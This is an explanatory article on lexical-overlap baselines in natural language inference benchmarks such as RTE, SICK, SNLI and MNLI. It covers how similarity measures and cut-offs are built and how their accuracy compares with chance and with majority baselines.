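# Lexical overlap in natural language inference benchmarks: why a similarity-only baseline can beat chance

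## The inference task and its benchmarks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another that is taken as true (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use NLI benchmarks, which are public collections of sentence pairs labelled by people, to measure how well computer programs handle meaning. On many of these benchmarks, a program that only measures the similarity of the two sentences labels more pairs correctly than guessing would. This is because lexical overlap, the degree to which the sentences share words, tends to be higher when the hypothesis follows from the premise.

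Most benchmarks use three labels, which Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, defined strictly. The label is entailment if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true, and contradiction if the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true. It is neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", and three hypotheses:

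| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The dogs may be adults, and there may be no stick. |

The task has practical uses, such as checking answers to questions. Suppose a program is asked what Peugeot manufactures and finds a news item about a politician's visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory. It can turn the candidate answer into a hypothesis, "Peugeot manufactures cars", and check whether the news item entails it. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave this example in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, a European research network. "Recognizing textual entailment"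 (RTE) is the older name for NLI.

### Entailment has a direction

*Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which describes a Burmese benchmark, gives the example that "I like soccer" entails "I like sports". The reverse does not hold, since a person who likes sports may like only tennis. Most similarity measures, however, are symmetric. A score based on the number of shared words stays the same when the premise and hypothesis are swapped, even if the correct label changes.

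*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tests, includes a set of sentence pairs with a label for each direction. One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". With the longer sentence as premise, the label is neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight. With the shorter sentence as premise, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one not flying.

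Some measures do depend on the order. Coverage, for instance, is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. It ranks the two directions of the hummingbird pair wrongly, with the neutral direction scoring higher. All six words of the shorter sentence occur in the longer one, so coverage is 100% in the neutral direction. In the entailment direction, only six of the eight words match, so coverage is 75%.

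### A looser standard than logic

The definitions above are stricter than the way people assign the labels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes several relations that NLI benchmarks can count as entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, whatever the two adjectives are. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" does not entail in either sense that some students failed, but most listeners would draw that conclusion. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the term "entailment by democracy" because the labels record what typical annotators think follows.

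The organisers of the first RTE challenge chose this standard deliberately. They counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it with the help of common background knowledge, and they accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. In one pair, the premise describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The label is "true", although in theory he could have died of his wounds in 1994. Background knowledge alone is not enough, however. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, sets out the rule that a premise does not entail a hypothesis that would be true regardless of it. In formal logic, by contrast, a statement that is true in all circumstances follows from any premise.

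In *Local Textual Inference*, an early critique by linguists, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) reviewed the development pairs of the first challenge and found labels they considered inconsistent or wrong. One pair required the reader to know that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. Another was labeled "false", apparently because the reader was not supposed to know that "Teen Spirit" is short for a Nirvana song. A third treated "becoming more difficult" as if it entailed "difficult", although a thing can become harder and still be easy, so a program that reasoned flawlessly would lose points on such pairs.

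Contradiction is also looser than in logic. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe one event, but both can be true if there were two boats. Assuming that every pair of sentences describes a single event leads to absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene.

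Annotators do not always agree on a pair's label. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments each for about a tenth of their pairs and counted a label as correct if at least three annotators chose it. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority label.

However, most inferences in these benchmarks stay close to the wording. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes explicit entailment, which follows from synonyms, paraphrase and grammar, from implied entailment, which requires a further step such as using world knowledge or interpreting a figure of speech. It puts the implied share at about 9% in SNLI and 4% in MNLI, the two largest of the benchmarks described next.

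### The benchmarks

**The RTE challenges** were a series of competitions that began in 2005. The first had 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs, mostly from news text, with two labels in equal numbers. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes the third, which had 1,600 pairs, some with premises as long as a paragraph, and an optional trial with three labels. The fourth, run in 2008 by NIST, the US standards institute, used three labels in the main competition. Half of its 1,000 pairs were entailments, 35% were neutral (then called "unknown") and 15% were contradictions, according to NIST's *TAC2008 RTE overview* (2008). Wang and colleagues later combined four of the challenges into a single two-label set of about 2,500 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs.

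**SICK** (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dates from 2014 and has three labels. Marelli and colleagues simplified descriptions of photographs and short videos, then edited them in fixed ways, such as adding a negation or rearranging the words. They paired the results into 4,934 training pairs and 4,906 test pairs. Each pair also has a score from 1 to 5 for how related the sentences are in meaning, which makes SICK one of the few benchmarks to record similarity and entailment separately.

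**SNLI**, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, was about a hundred times as large as its predecessors. It has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. The premises are photograph captions, mostly taken from the Flickr30k collection. For each premise, paid online workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, so the labels are almost equally common.

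**MNLI**, the Multi-Genre corpus of 2018, extends the same method beyond captions. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman took premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. The corpus has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 each for development and testing, again with three labels. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training pairs, so half of the test set measures how well a program handles genres it was not trained on.

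### Training, testing and baselines

A program that learns from examples needs two separate collections of pairs. The training set contains pairs with their correct labels, and the learning procedure adjusts the program to make its answers match those labels. The test set contains pairs that were not used in training. Without that separation, a program could get a perfect score by storing the answers. Many benchmarks also include a development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a program before the final test.

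The usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = number of pairs with the correct label ÷ number of pairs in the test set

A program that labels 480 of 800 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 60%. Whether that is good depends on the accuracy of a much simpler method, called a baseline. The lowest baseline in common use is chance, the expected accuracy of uniform guessing, which is one third with three labels and one half with two. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. On SICK, where more than half of the pairs are neutral, Marelli and colleagues report a majority baseline of 56.7%, far above chance.

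A similarity-only baseline is a rule or classifier whose only input is one or a few similarity scores for the pair. A minimal version labels a pair as entailment if its coverage exceeds the threshold that works best on the training set.

Many tests use only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, the second of which combines contradiction and neutral. Researchers can merge the labels before training or convert the model's answers afterwards. If the model gives a probability for each label, they can either convert its top label or first add the probabilities of contradiction and neutral. These methods can give different answers. If a model gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, its top label is entailment, but non-entailment totals 60%. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, converted the top label and found that adding the probabilities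 made little difference, because their models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label.

Merging the three labels into two also raises the chance baseline from one third to one half. On SNLI, where the three labels are nearly equally common, the majority baseline roughly doubles, to the 66% that Bowman and colleagues report for the two-label version. An accuracy of 60% on SNLI would therefore be well above both baselines with three labels, but below the majority baseline with two.

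A high score can also come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a benchmark but is not a valid reason for it. McCoy and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition network that usually recognises monkeys but may label a monkey with a guitar as a human, because guitars appeared with people in its training pictures. In NLI, the word "not" is common in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" wherever "not" occurs. An ordinary test set does little to expose this, because its pairs usually come from the same process as the training pairs and the cue works there too.

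### Why it is odd that similarity works at all

A program that only counts shared words ignores most of what determines whether one sentence entails another. It ignores word order, so it gives "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" the same score as premises for "The actor paid the judge", although only the first entails it. It treats negation like any other word, even though "I don't care" contains every word of "I care" and contradicts it. It also ignores word meaning, so "killed" is no closer to "murdered" than to "thanked".

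Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that simple matching "cannot work as a technique to detect entailments". Leaving words out of a sentence often preserves its truth, as when "Ames was a clever spy" entails "Ames was a spy". Negation reverses the relation, so "Ames wasn't a spy" entails the longer sentence "Ames wasn't a clever spy". Their conclusion is hard to dispute as a point about language, and the example of the dogs in the field supports it. Coverage there is 25% for the entailed hypothesis, 29% for the contradiction and 38% for the neutral one, so a rule that treats the highest overlap as entailment picks the neutral hypothesis.

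Matching can still score above chance on a benchmark. The year that argument appeared, a simple classifier that used only word overlap reached 56.8% on the first RTE test set, where guessing gives 50%. The margin is small, but on 800 pairs random answers would exceed even 54.6% less than 1% of the time. The classifier beat chance even though the PASCAL organisers had told their annotators to avoid a close link between overlap and entailment.

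Designers of new benchmarks still have to account for lexical overlap. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a benchmark on Southeast Asian cultures, tests a word-overlap rule on it, and includes a filtering step that makes the rule less accurate. Older benchmarks are also still used to test current systems. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs and gave what was left to large language models. Models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models, they kept only 14% to 29%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the robustness on familiar benchmarks to shortcuts in the data, and found no link with the models' earlier exposure to the test pairs. Their test does not isolate lexical overlap, because other cues also remain after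 the nouns are removed.

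## How to build a similarity-only baseline

A similarity-only baseline turns each sentence pair into a number and then turns that number into a label. Building one takes seven steps:

1. Split the premise and the hypothesis into words.
2. Decide whether to drop stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") and whether to treat forms of a word, such as "dog" and "dogs", as the same.
3. Compute a similarity score for every pair in the training set.
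4. Find the cut-offs on that score that give the highest accuracy on the training set.
5. Assign a label to each band of scores that the cut-offs create.
6. Freeze the rule, so that nothing in it changes from then on.
7. Apply the rule to the test set and report its accuracy.

### Preparing the words

The usual way to split a sentence into words is to lowercase it, strip the punctuation and split at the spaces. Without the first two steps, "Dogs" would not match "dogs", and "field." would not match "field". Contractions need their own rule, since "isn't" matches neither "is" nor "not" unless the program splits it.

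Stop words create overlap between unrelated sentences. For example, the SICK pair "A woman is riding a horse" and "A man is opening a small package that contains headphones" share "a" and "is". Dropping stop words removes this noise but can also remove information. Many standard lists include "not", and without it "The man is not stirring the sauce" becomes identical to "The man is stirring the sauce". For their SICK baseline, Marelli and colleagues tuned the number of stop words on the training pairs.

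Word forms also affect the overlap count. In another SICK pair, "The horse is being ridden by a man" entails "A man is riding the horse". Five of the six words in the hypothesis occur in the premise. If the program first reduces every word to its dictionary form, "ridden" and "riding" both become "ride", and all six match.

### Measuring similarity

Let P and H be the sets of distinct words in the premise and the hypothesis. P ∩ H is the set of words that occur in both, P ∪ H is the set of words that occur in at least one, and vertical bars stand for the number of words in a set. The two simplest measures are:

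coverage = |P ∩ H| ÷ |H|

Jaccard similarity = |P ∩ H| ÷ |P ∪ H|

Coverage suits NLI better than Jaccard similarity because it is not symmetric. Jaccard similarity also falls with every unmatched word in the premise, even though extra information in a premise rarely stops it from entailing the hypothesis. If a premise of 100 distinct words contains all ten words of a hypothesis, coverage is 1.0 but Jaccard similarity is 0.10. The effect is smaller on SNLI, where Bowman and colleagues report an average of 14.1 words per premise and 8.3 per hypothesis. At those lengths, Jaccard similarity cannot exceed about 0.59.

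Papers define overlap differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. This measure equals coverage when the hypothesis is the shorter text. Unlike coverage, it stays the same when the premise and hypothesis are swapped, so both directions of the hummingbird pair would score 100%.

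Coverage and Jaccard similarity ignore word order and meaning, and they count "the" as heavily as a rare name. Inverse document frequency (IDF) corrects the last of these problems by giving rare words more weight:

idf(w) = log(N ÷ N(w))

Here N is the number of documents in some large collection, and N(w) is the number that contain the word w. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that occurs in 5,000 of them has a weight of 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and a word that occurs in ten has a weight of 6.9. Coverage then becomes a share of weight:

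weighted coverage = total idf of the words in P ∩ H ÷ total idf of the words in H

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, uses this measure to compare a model's output with a reference text. It leaves out one question whose answer key contains no words, which would make the formula divide by zero. Dropping stop words can also leave a very short hypothesis with no words, so a baseline that does this needs a default score for such cases.

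A system from the first RTE challenge shows the effect of weighting. Jijkoun and de Rijke (2006), in *Recognizing Textual Entailment*, took their weights from word frequencies in newspaper text. In one pair, the premise is that a small bronze bust of Spencer Tracy sold for $174,000, and the hypothesis is that it made $180,447. Seven of the nine words in the hypothesis match, so coverage is 78%. The system scored the pair only 0.44, compared with 0.88 for a true entailment about a European election. Exact prices are rare in newspapers, so the mismatched price counted heavily. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring formula, which subtracts the weight of each unmatched word and so gives scores from −1 to 1. With equal weights and exact matching, the pair would have scored 0.56.

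Edit distance takes word order into account. It is the lowest total cost of deleting, inserting and substituting words to turn the premise into the hypothesis. A program finds it by filling in a table, where D(i, j) is the cost of turning the first i words of the premise into the first j words of the hypothesis. Starting from D(0, 0) = 0, each entry is the smallest of three values:

- D(i − 1, j) + the cost of a deletion
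- D(i, j − 1) + the cost of an insertion
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + the cost of a substitution, which is zero if the two words are the same

The last entry in the table is the distance. If every edit counts as 1, dividing the distance by the length of the longer sentence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Bowman and colleagues used SNLI to test a version that drops stop words and tunes the weights of insertions, deletions and substitutions on the training set. Tuning can make the measure directional by giving deletions less weight than insertions, which suits entailment because an entailed hypothesis often leaves out parts of the premise. Edit distance still ignores meaning, and it handles rearranged sentences badly. Turning "The horse is being ridden by a man" into "A man is riding the horse" takes seven edits, only one fewer than replacing the whole premise.

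None of these measures can tell that puppies are dogs. Sentence embeddings can capture some of this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a sentence, after training that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), which compares how people and language models reply in conversation, computes this score with a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It also computes a purely lexical score by applying the cosine formula to IDF-weighted word counts.

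Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it ignores the direction of entailment. An embedding can also miss part of a long text. *From Small to Large* used the same embedding model with a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off the ends of the 229 longest questions. Embeddings are also not always worth the extra computation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared embedding similarity with word overlap on a different task, choosing between the answers of AI search agents by how well each agent's text matched the documents it had retrieved. Embedding similarity was less accurate and took roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

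### From scores to labels

With two labels, the baseline needs only one cut-off. It predicts entailment if the score is at or above the cut-off and non-entailment otherwise. To find the cut-off, a program sorts the training pairs by score, tries a value between each score and the next, and keeps the one that labels the most pairs correctly.

Jijkoun and de Rijke chose a cut-off using the 567 development pairs of the first RTE challenge. For plain word overlap, the best cut-off was 0.3 on their scale, which corresponds to coverage of 65%. But a different value would have been best on the test pairs, so a cut-off for plain overlap may not carry over from one set of pairs to another. They also pooled all the pairs and split them at random ten times, choosing a new cut-off each time, and the accuracy of plain overlap ranged from 52.5% to 56.5%.

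A cut-off chosen from a small training set is less reliable. Because of a programming error, Jijkoun and de Rijke used only half of the development pairs to choose the cut-off for their official entry, which also used weights and word similarity. They got 0.5 instead of 0.4, which lowered their test score by 1.8 percentage points. They concluded that at least several hundred pairs are necessary, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

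Three labels require two cut-offs. The usual mapping is:

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| At or above the high cut-off | Entailment |
| Between the cut-offs | Contradiction |
| Below the low cut-off | Neutral |

*SEA-NLI* applies this mapping to Jaccard similarity. Contradiction goes in the middle band because a contradictory hypothesis often keeps the subject of the premise and changes a detail, but the order may differ on another benchmark. Three labels can be assigned to three bands in six ways, and a program can try them all on the training set. If the cut-offs move in steps of 0.05 between 0 and 1, there are 210 pairs of cut-offs and 1,260 rules to compare, which takes little time.

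A baseline with several scores, such as coverage in both directions, can use a simple classifier instead of cut-offs. Logistic regression is a common choice. It multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the totals into a probability for each label.

### A worked example

The premise of the SNLI example, "Two dogs are running through a field", has seven words. With all words counted, its three hypotheses score as follows:

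| Label | Hypothesis | Shared words | Coverage | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | are | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | are, running, a | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | are, a | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

Jaccard similarity ranks the hypotheses in the same wrong order as coverage, so the rule fails with either measure. With the usual three-label mapping, no pair of cut-offs labels more than one hypothesis correctly, which is what guessing achieves on average. With two labels, the best cut-off is so high that the rule never predicts entailment, and it gets two of the three hypotheses right, the same as the majority baseline.

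Dropping the stop words does not help either. The only remaining match is "running", so the neutral hypothesis has coverage of 1/4 and the other two have zero.

The rule correctly predicts entailment for a SICK pair with the premise "A man is hurriedly getting into a car in a garage" and the hypothesis "A man is getting into a car". All six distinct words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so coverage is 100% and the prediction is the same at any cut-off. Swapping the sentences lowers coverage to 6/9, or 67%. Coverage should fall, because a man getting into a car may not be hurrying or in a garage. Jaccard similarity, by contrast, is 0.67 in either order.

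A similarity-only baseline beats chance when a benchmark has more pairs like the one about the car than like the one about the dogs. The signal holds only on average and can be weak. Jijkoun and de Rijke plotted the scores of all 1,367 pairs in the first RTE challenge and found that entailments and non-entailments were most common at nearly the same score. Without its special rule for negation, their system beat chance only because the scores of non-entailments were more spread out, with more at the low end.

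### Common mistakes

**Tuning on the test set.** Choosing the cut-off that works best on the test pairs inflates the result. Suppose a score has no relation to the labels. On 800 test pairs, half of them entailments, the best cut-off would still average about 52% accuracy. Those two points are about half the margin over chance that Jijkoun and de Rijke report for plain overlap. With 10,000 pairs, the inflation shrinks to about 0.6 points. Trying several similarity measures or stop-word lists and reporting whichever does best on the test set also inflates the result. In a 2015 notebook for CS224u, Stanford's course on natural language understanding, Potts has the class swear "on our honor as scholars" not to use the test data until development is complete.

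The similarity score should depend as little as possible on sentence length, because hypotheses with different labels may differ in length, and the score would then reflect that difference as well as similarity. Szymanski points out in *Recognizing Textual Entailment With a Modified BLEU Algorithm* that BLEU, a score designed for judging machine translations, penalises short sentences, and that hypotheses are often short. Bowman and colleagues' simplest classifier for SNLI used BLEU, word overlap and the difference in length between the two sentences, so its accuracy does not measure similarity alone. Even coverage depends somewhat on length, because a longer premise matches more words of any hypothesis by accident.

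One way to detect the problem is to build a second baseline that uses only the length of the hypothesis, as *SEA-NLI* does. Another is to measure accidental overlap by pairing each hypothesis with a random premise. *From Small to Large* uses this kind of check on models' attempts to reconstruct exam questions. The attempts recovered about 12% of the weighted words in the right question, compared with 5.6% for a different question chosen at random.

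In a later notebook for the same course, Potts (2020) defines "word overlap" features that give the classifier the shared words themselves instead of a similarity score. The classifier learns a separate weight for each word. If one pair shares only "are" and another shares only "outdoors", both may have coverage of 1/4, but the classifier can give them different labels. It can therefore learn that a particular word tends to appear with a particular label, independently of how similar the sentences are.

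In the 2015 notebook, the program started with 1,397 shared words from SICK and kept the 203 whose presence was most clearly associated with the labels. The resulting classifier labelled 68% of the training pairs correctly but only 58% of the development pairs, which suggests that it had learned quirks of individual words. A rule with two cut-offs is much less likely to overfit in this way. Word identities help a great deal on SNLI, which has enough examples to learn from. Bowman and colleagues' classifier reached 78.2% accuracy with them and 50.4% without them.

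Even a small addition can give a classifier information other than similarity. Jijkoun and de Rijke's full system rejects entailment if exactly one of the sentences contains "not", which is sensible but relies on the identity of a word. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is a single score, but a classifier that receives the embeddings themselves has access to much of the sentences' content. IDF weights are acceptable because they come from word frequencies in unlabelled text and the classifier receives only the final score. Each of these cases can be tested by checking whether two pairs with the same similarity scores always get the same label, as they must in a similarity-only baseline.

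## What the baseline scores, and what counts as chance

A baseline that uses only word overlap beats uniform guessing by about 4 percentage points on the first RTE challenge and by 23 points on SICK. On SICK, however, it does no better than always answering "neutral". Whether a baseline beats chance can therefore depend on how chance is defined.

### Published scores

The RTE challenges provide the longest series of scores. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues) compares the first five challenges using a word-overlap baseline by Mehdad and Magnini. Mehdad and Magnini built eight versions, one for each combination of three choices: whether to drop stop words, whether to reduce words to their dictionary forms, and whether to adjust the number of shared words for length. The comparison uses the version that drops stop words and simply counts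 the remaining shared words.

The MNLI scores come from research on models that rely too much on simple cues. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) and *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) each train a classifier on overlap cues to measure or reduce another model's dependence on them.

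The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column lists what each baseline can see besides similarity.

| Test set | Labels | Baseline | Accuracy | Chance | Majority | Also sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 | 2 | Word overlap (Jijkoun and de Rijke) | 54.3 | 50 | 50 | Nothing |
| RTE-1 | 2 | Number of shared words (Bentivogli and colleagues) | 55.4 | 50 | 50 | Length, indirectly |
| RTE-2 | 2 | Same | 54.4 | 50 | 50 | Length, indirectly |
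| RTE-3 | 2 | Same | 62.4 | 50 | About 50 | Length, indirectly |
| RTE-4 | 2 | Same | 56.6 | 50 | 50 | Length, indirectly |
| RTE-5 | 2 | Same | 57.5 | 50 | 50 | Length, indirectly |
| RTE-3 | 2 | Edit distance (Bowman and colleagues) | 61.9 | 50 | About 50 | Nothing |
| SICK | 2 | Same | 65.4 | 50 | 71 | Nothing |
| SNLI | 2 | Same | 71.9 | 50 | 66 | Nothing |
| SICK | 3 | Word overlap (Marelli and colleagues) | 56.2 | 33.3 | 56.7 | Nothing |
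| SICK | 3 | BLEU, overlap and length difference (Bowman and colleagues) | 69.6 | 33.3 | 56.7 | Length |
| SNLI | 3 | Same | 50.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | Length |
| SNLI | 3 | List of shared words (Potts) | 43.4 | 33.3 | 33.5 | Word identities |
| SNLI | 3 | Overlap and other cues (He and colleagues) | 76.7 | 33.3 | 34.2 | Word identities, length, negation |
| MNLI | 3 | Same | 65.4 | 33.3 | 35.4 | Word identities, length, negation |
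| MNLI | 3 | Sentences with unshared words hidden (Asael and colleagues) | 56.3 | 33.3 | 35.2 | Word identities, order, length |

The MNLI scores are for development pairs because the test labels are not public. He et al. used pairs from the same genres as the training set, while Asael et al. used pairs from other genres. Potts tested on pairs held out from the SNLI training set.

Bentivogli and colleagues report that in the test set of the third RTE challenge, entailed hypotheses shared 70% of their words with the premise on average, compared with 56% for the others. This 14-point gap was the largest of the five challenges. The gaps in the first two were 5 and 7 points. The baseline scored 62.4% on the third challenge, above the median of 61.75% for the teams' best attempts.

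On SNLI, edit distance reaches 71.9% accuracy with two labels, and the classifier by Bowman and colleagues reaches 50.4% with three. The classifier improves more on the majority baseline, removing about 25% of the three-label baseline's errors, while edit distance removes about 17% of the two-label baseline's errors.

### Which scores measure similarity alone

Only the plain overlap and edit-distance rows measure similarity alone. A raw count of shared words comes close, but it also reflects length, because a long hypothesis can share more words than a short one.

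Sentence length alone gives some information about the label. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a classifier whose only inputs were the lengths of the two sentences, their average and their difference. It scored 41.3% on MNLI, 6.1 points above the majority baseline. Length may therefore account for part of the margin that Bowman and colleagues' classifier achieved on SNLI. Memorised examples do not explain that margin, since their classifier scored slightly lower on the training pairs (49.4%) than on the test pairs.

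Knowing which words the sentences share is not necessarily more useful than knowing how many they share. Potts's classifier used the identity of every shared word but scored 7 points lower than the SNLI classifier that used only similarity and length. The comparison is not quite fair, because Potts trained on roughly 38,000 pairs and Bowman and colleagues trained on about 550,000.

Besides Jaccard similarity, the classifier by He and colleagues used the shared words, the words that occur only in the hypothesis, the difference in length, and whether "not" or "n't" was present. The two sets of words together contain every word of the hypothesis, so the classifier could use any cue available to a hypothesis-only baseline. Its score of 76.7% on SNLI is therefore weak evidence of how well similarity alone predicts the label.

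Asael and colleagues joined the premise and hypothesis into one text, hid every word that did not occur in both, and trained BART, a neural language model, to predict the label from what was left. The input still showed which words matched, where they appeared and how many words were hidden. A similarity score contains none of these details, so BART's 56.3% is an estimate of what the overlapping text reveals about the label, not of what a similarity-only baseline would achieve.

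Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built something closer to a similarity-only baseline for MNLI. Their classifier has five inputs:

- whether the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise in the same order
- whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise
- coverage
- the average distance in meaning between a word in one sentence and its closest match in the other, computed from word embeddings
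- the largest of those distances

Clark and colleagues report accuracies for the models they trained with the classifier's help, but not for the classifier itself. Its three-label accuracy would also be limited, because they made it give neutral and contradiction the same probability. On a test set with equally common labels, even if it told entailment apart from the other two labels every time, it would get that third right and half of the remaining two thirds by guessing, for a total of 67%.

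The table therefore has no similarity-only accuracy for MNLI. The nearest equivalent on a three-label benchmark other than SICK is in *SEA-NLI*, where two cut-offs on Jaccard similarity give 54% accuracy on the standard test set.

### Chance or the majority baseline

When all labels are equally common, uniform guessing and the majority baseline have the same expected accuracy, so the choice between them does not matter. This is true of the RTE challenges and nearly true of three-label SNLI and MNLI. It is not true of SICK, where 2,790 of the 4,906 test pairs are neutral. (That is 56.9%, slightly more than the 56.7% that Marelli and colleagues report.)

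Uniform guessing is the right comparison for a method that has no information about how common each label is. A baseline with tuned cut-offs has that information, because the training set shows which label is most common. It therefore has to beat the majority baseline to show that similarity improved its accuracy. On SICK, word overlap scores half a point below the majority baseline.

This does not prove that overlap is useless on SICK. The accuracy that a rule would reach by luck depends on how often it predicts each label:

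accuracy by luck = sum over the labels of (share of predictions with that label × share of pairs with that label)

A rule that predicts "neutral" for nearly every pair would score about 57% by chance, so the overlap baseline's 56.2% would be no evidence that it uses useful information. A rule that predicts each label as often as the label occurs would score only 0.569² + 0.286² + 0.145², or about 43%, by chance, and 56.2% would be 13 points better. Marelli and colleagues tested random labels in these proportions, which they call the probability baseline, and got 41.8%. They do not report how often the overlap baseline predicted each label, so its accuracy is consistent with either case.

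Other results show that similarity does carry information on SICK. The classifier with BLEU, overlap and length difference beats the majority baseline by 13 points. An even simpler rule uses SICK's human relatedness scores, predicting entailment for pairs in the top band, from 4 to 5, and neutral for the rest. The label counts that Marelli and colleagues give for each band imply that this rule labels 3,802 of the 4,906 test pairs (77.5%) correctly. That is 21 points above the majority baseline and slightly above the median system in the 2014 competition (77.1%). The rule is not a practical baseline because it needs human ratings, but it shows that word overlap does poorly partly because it is a crude measure of similarity.

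The two-label edit-distance score on SICK, 65.4%, is harder to explain because it is well below the majority baseline of 71%. A high enough cut-off would have matched that baseline, so the program that Bowman and colleagues used probably did not choose its settings for accuracy alone. A second program from the same software package scored 71.4%, exactly the share of non-entailments in the test set, so it may have predicted non-entailment for every pair.

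### What other measures add

A confusion matrix shows how often a system gave each answer to pairs with each correct label. NIST's *RTE Track Results (2-Way Task)* includes one for an entry by FBK-irst, an Italian research institute, in the fifth RTE challenge:

| Correct label | Predicted entailment | Predicted non-entailment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 238 | 62 | 300 |
| Non-entailment | 177 | 123 | 300 |

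The entry scored pairs by edit distance, based on word insertions and deletions. It lost 1.5 points without its list of 572 very common words, according to ACL's *RTE5* page, which reports tests in which teams removed one part of their system at a time.

The accuracy is (238 + 123) ÷ 600, or 60.2%. The system correctly classified 79% of the entailments but only 41% of the non-entailments. Most of its errors were non-entailments whose sentences were similar enough to pass the cut-off.

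Plain word overlap had the same tendency in the first challenge. From the precision and recall that Jijkoun and de Rijke report, it predicted entailment for 520 of the 800 test pairs and was wrong about 243 of them. Precision and recall are two ways of scoring one label:

- **Recall** is the share of pairs with the label that the system finds.
- **Precision** is the share of the system's predictions of the label that are correct.
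- **F1** combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over all labels, and macro-F1 is the average F1. Both give a rare label as much influence as a common one. Their effect is large on SICK, where only 712 test pairs are contradictions:

| Method on three-label SICK | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 31.0% |
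| Always "neutral" | 56.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Entailment if relatedness is 4 to 5, otherwise neutral | 77.5% | 61.2% | 55.6% |

Balanced accuracy, the average recall across labels, removes the advantage of always giving the most common label. The majority baseline labels every pair neutral, so its recall is 1 for neutral and 0 for the other two labels. Its balanced accuracy is therefore one third, the same as for uniform guessing. Its macro-F1 is lower than that of uniform guessing because its F1 is zero for two of the three labels.

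The relatedness rule also scores much lower on both measures. It finds 95% of the entailments and 88% of the neutral pairs, but it never predicts contradiction. Its accuracy is still 77.5% because contradictions make up less than 15% of the test set. That figure would greatly overstate the rule's usefulness in a program that has to recognise contradictions, such as one that finds conflicting statements in two documents.

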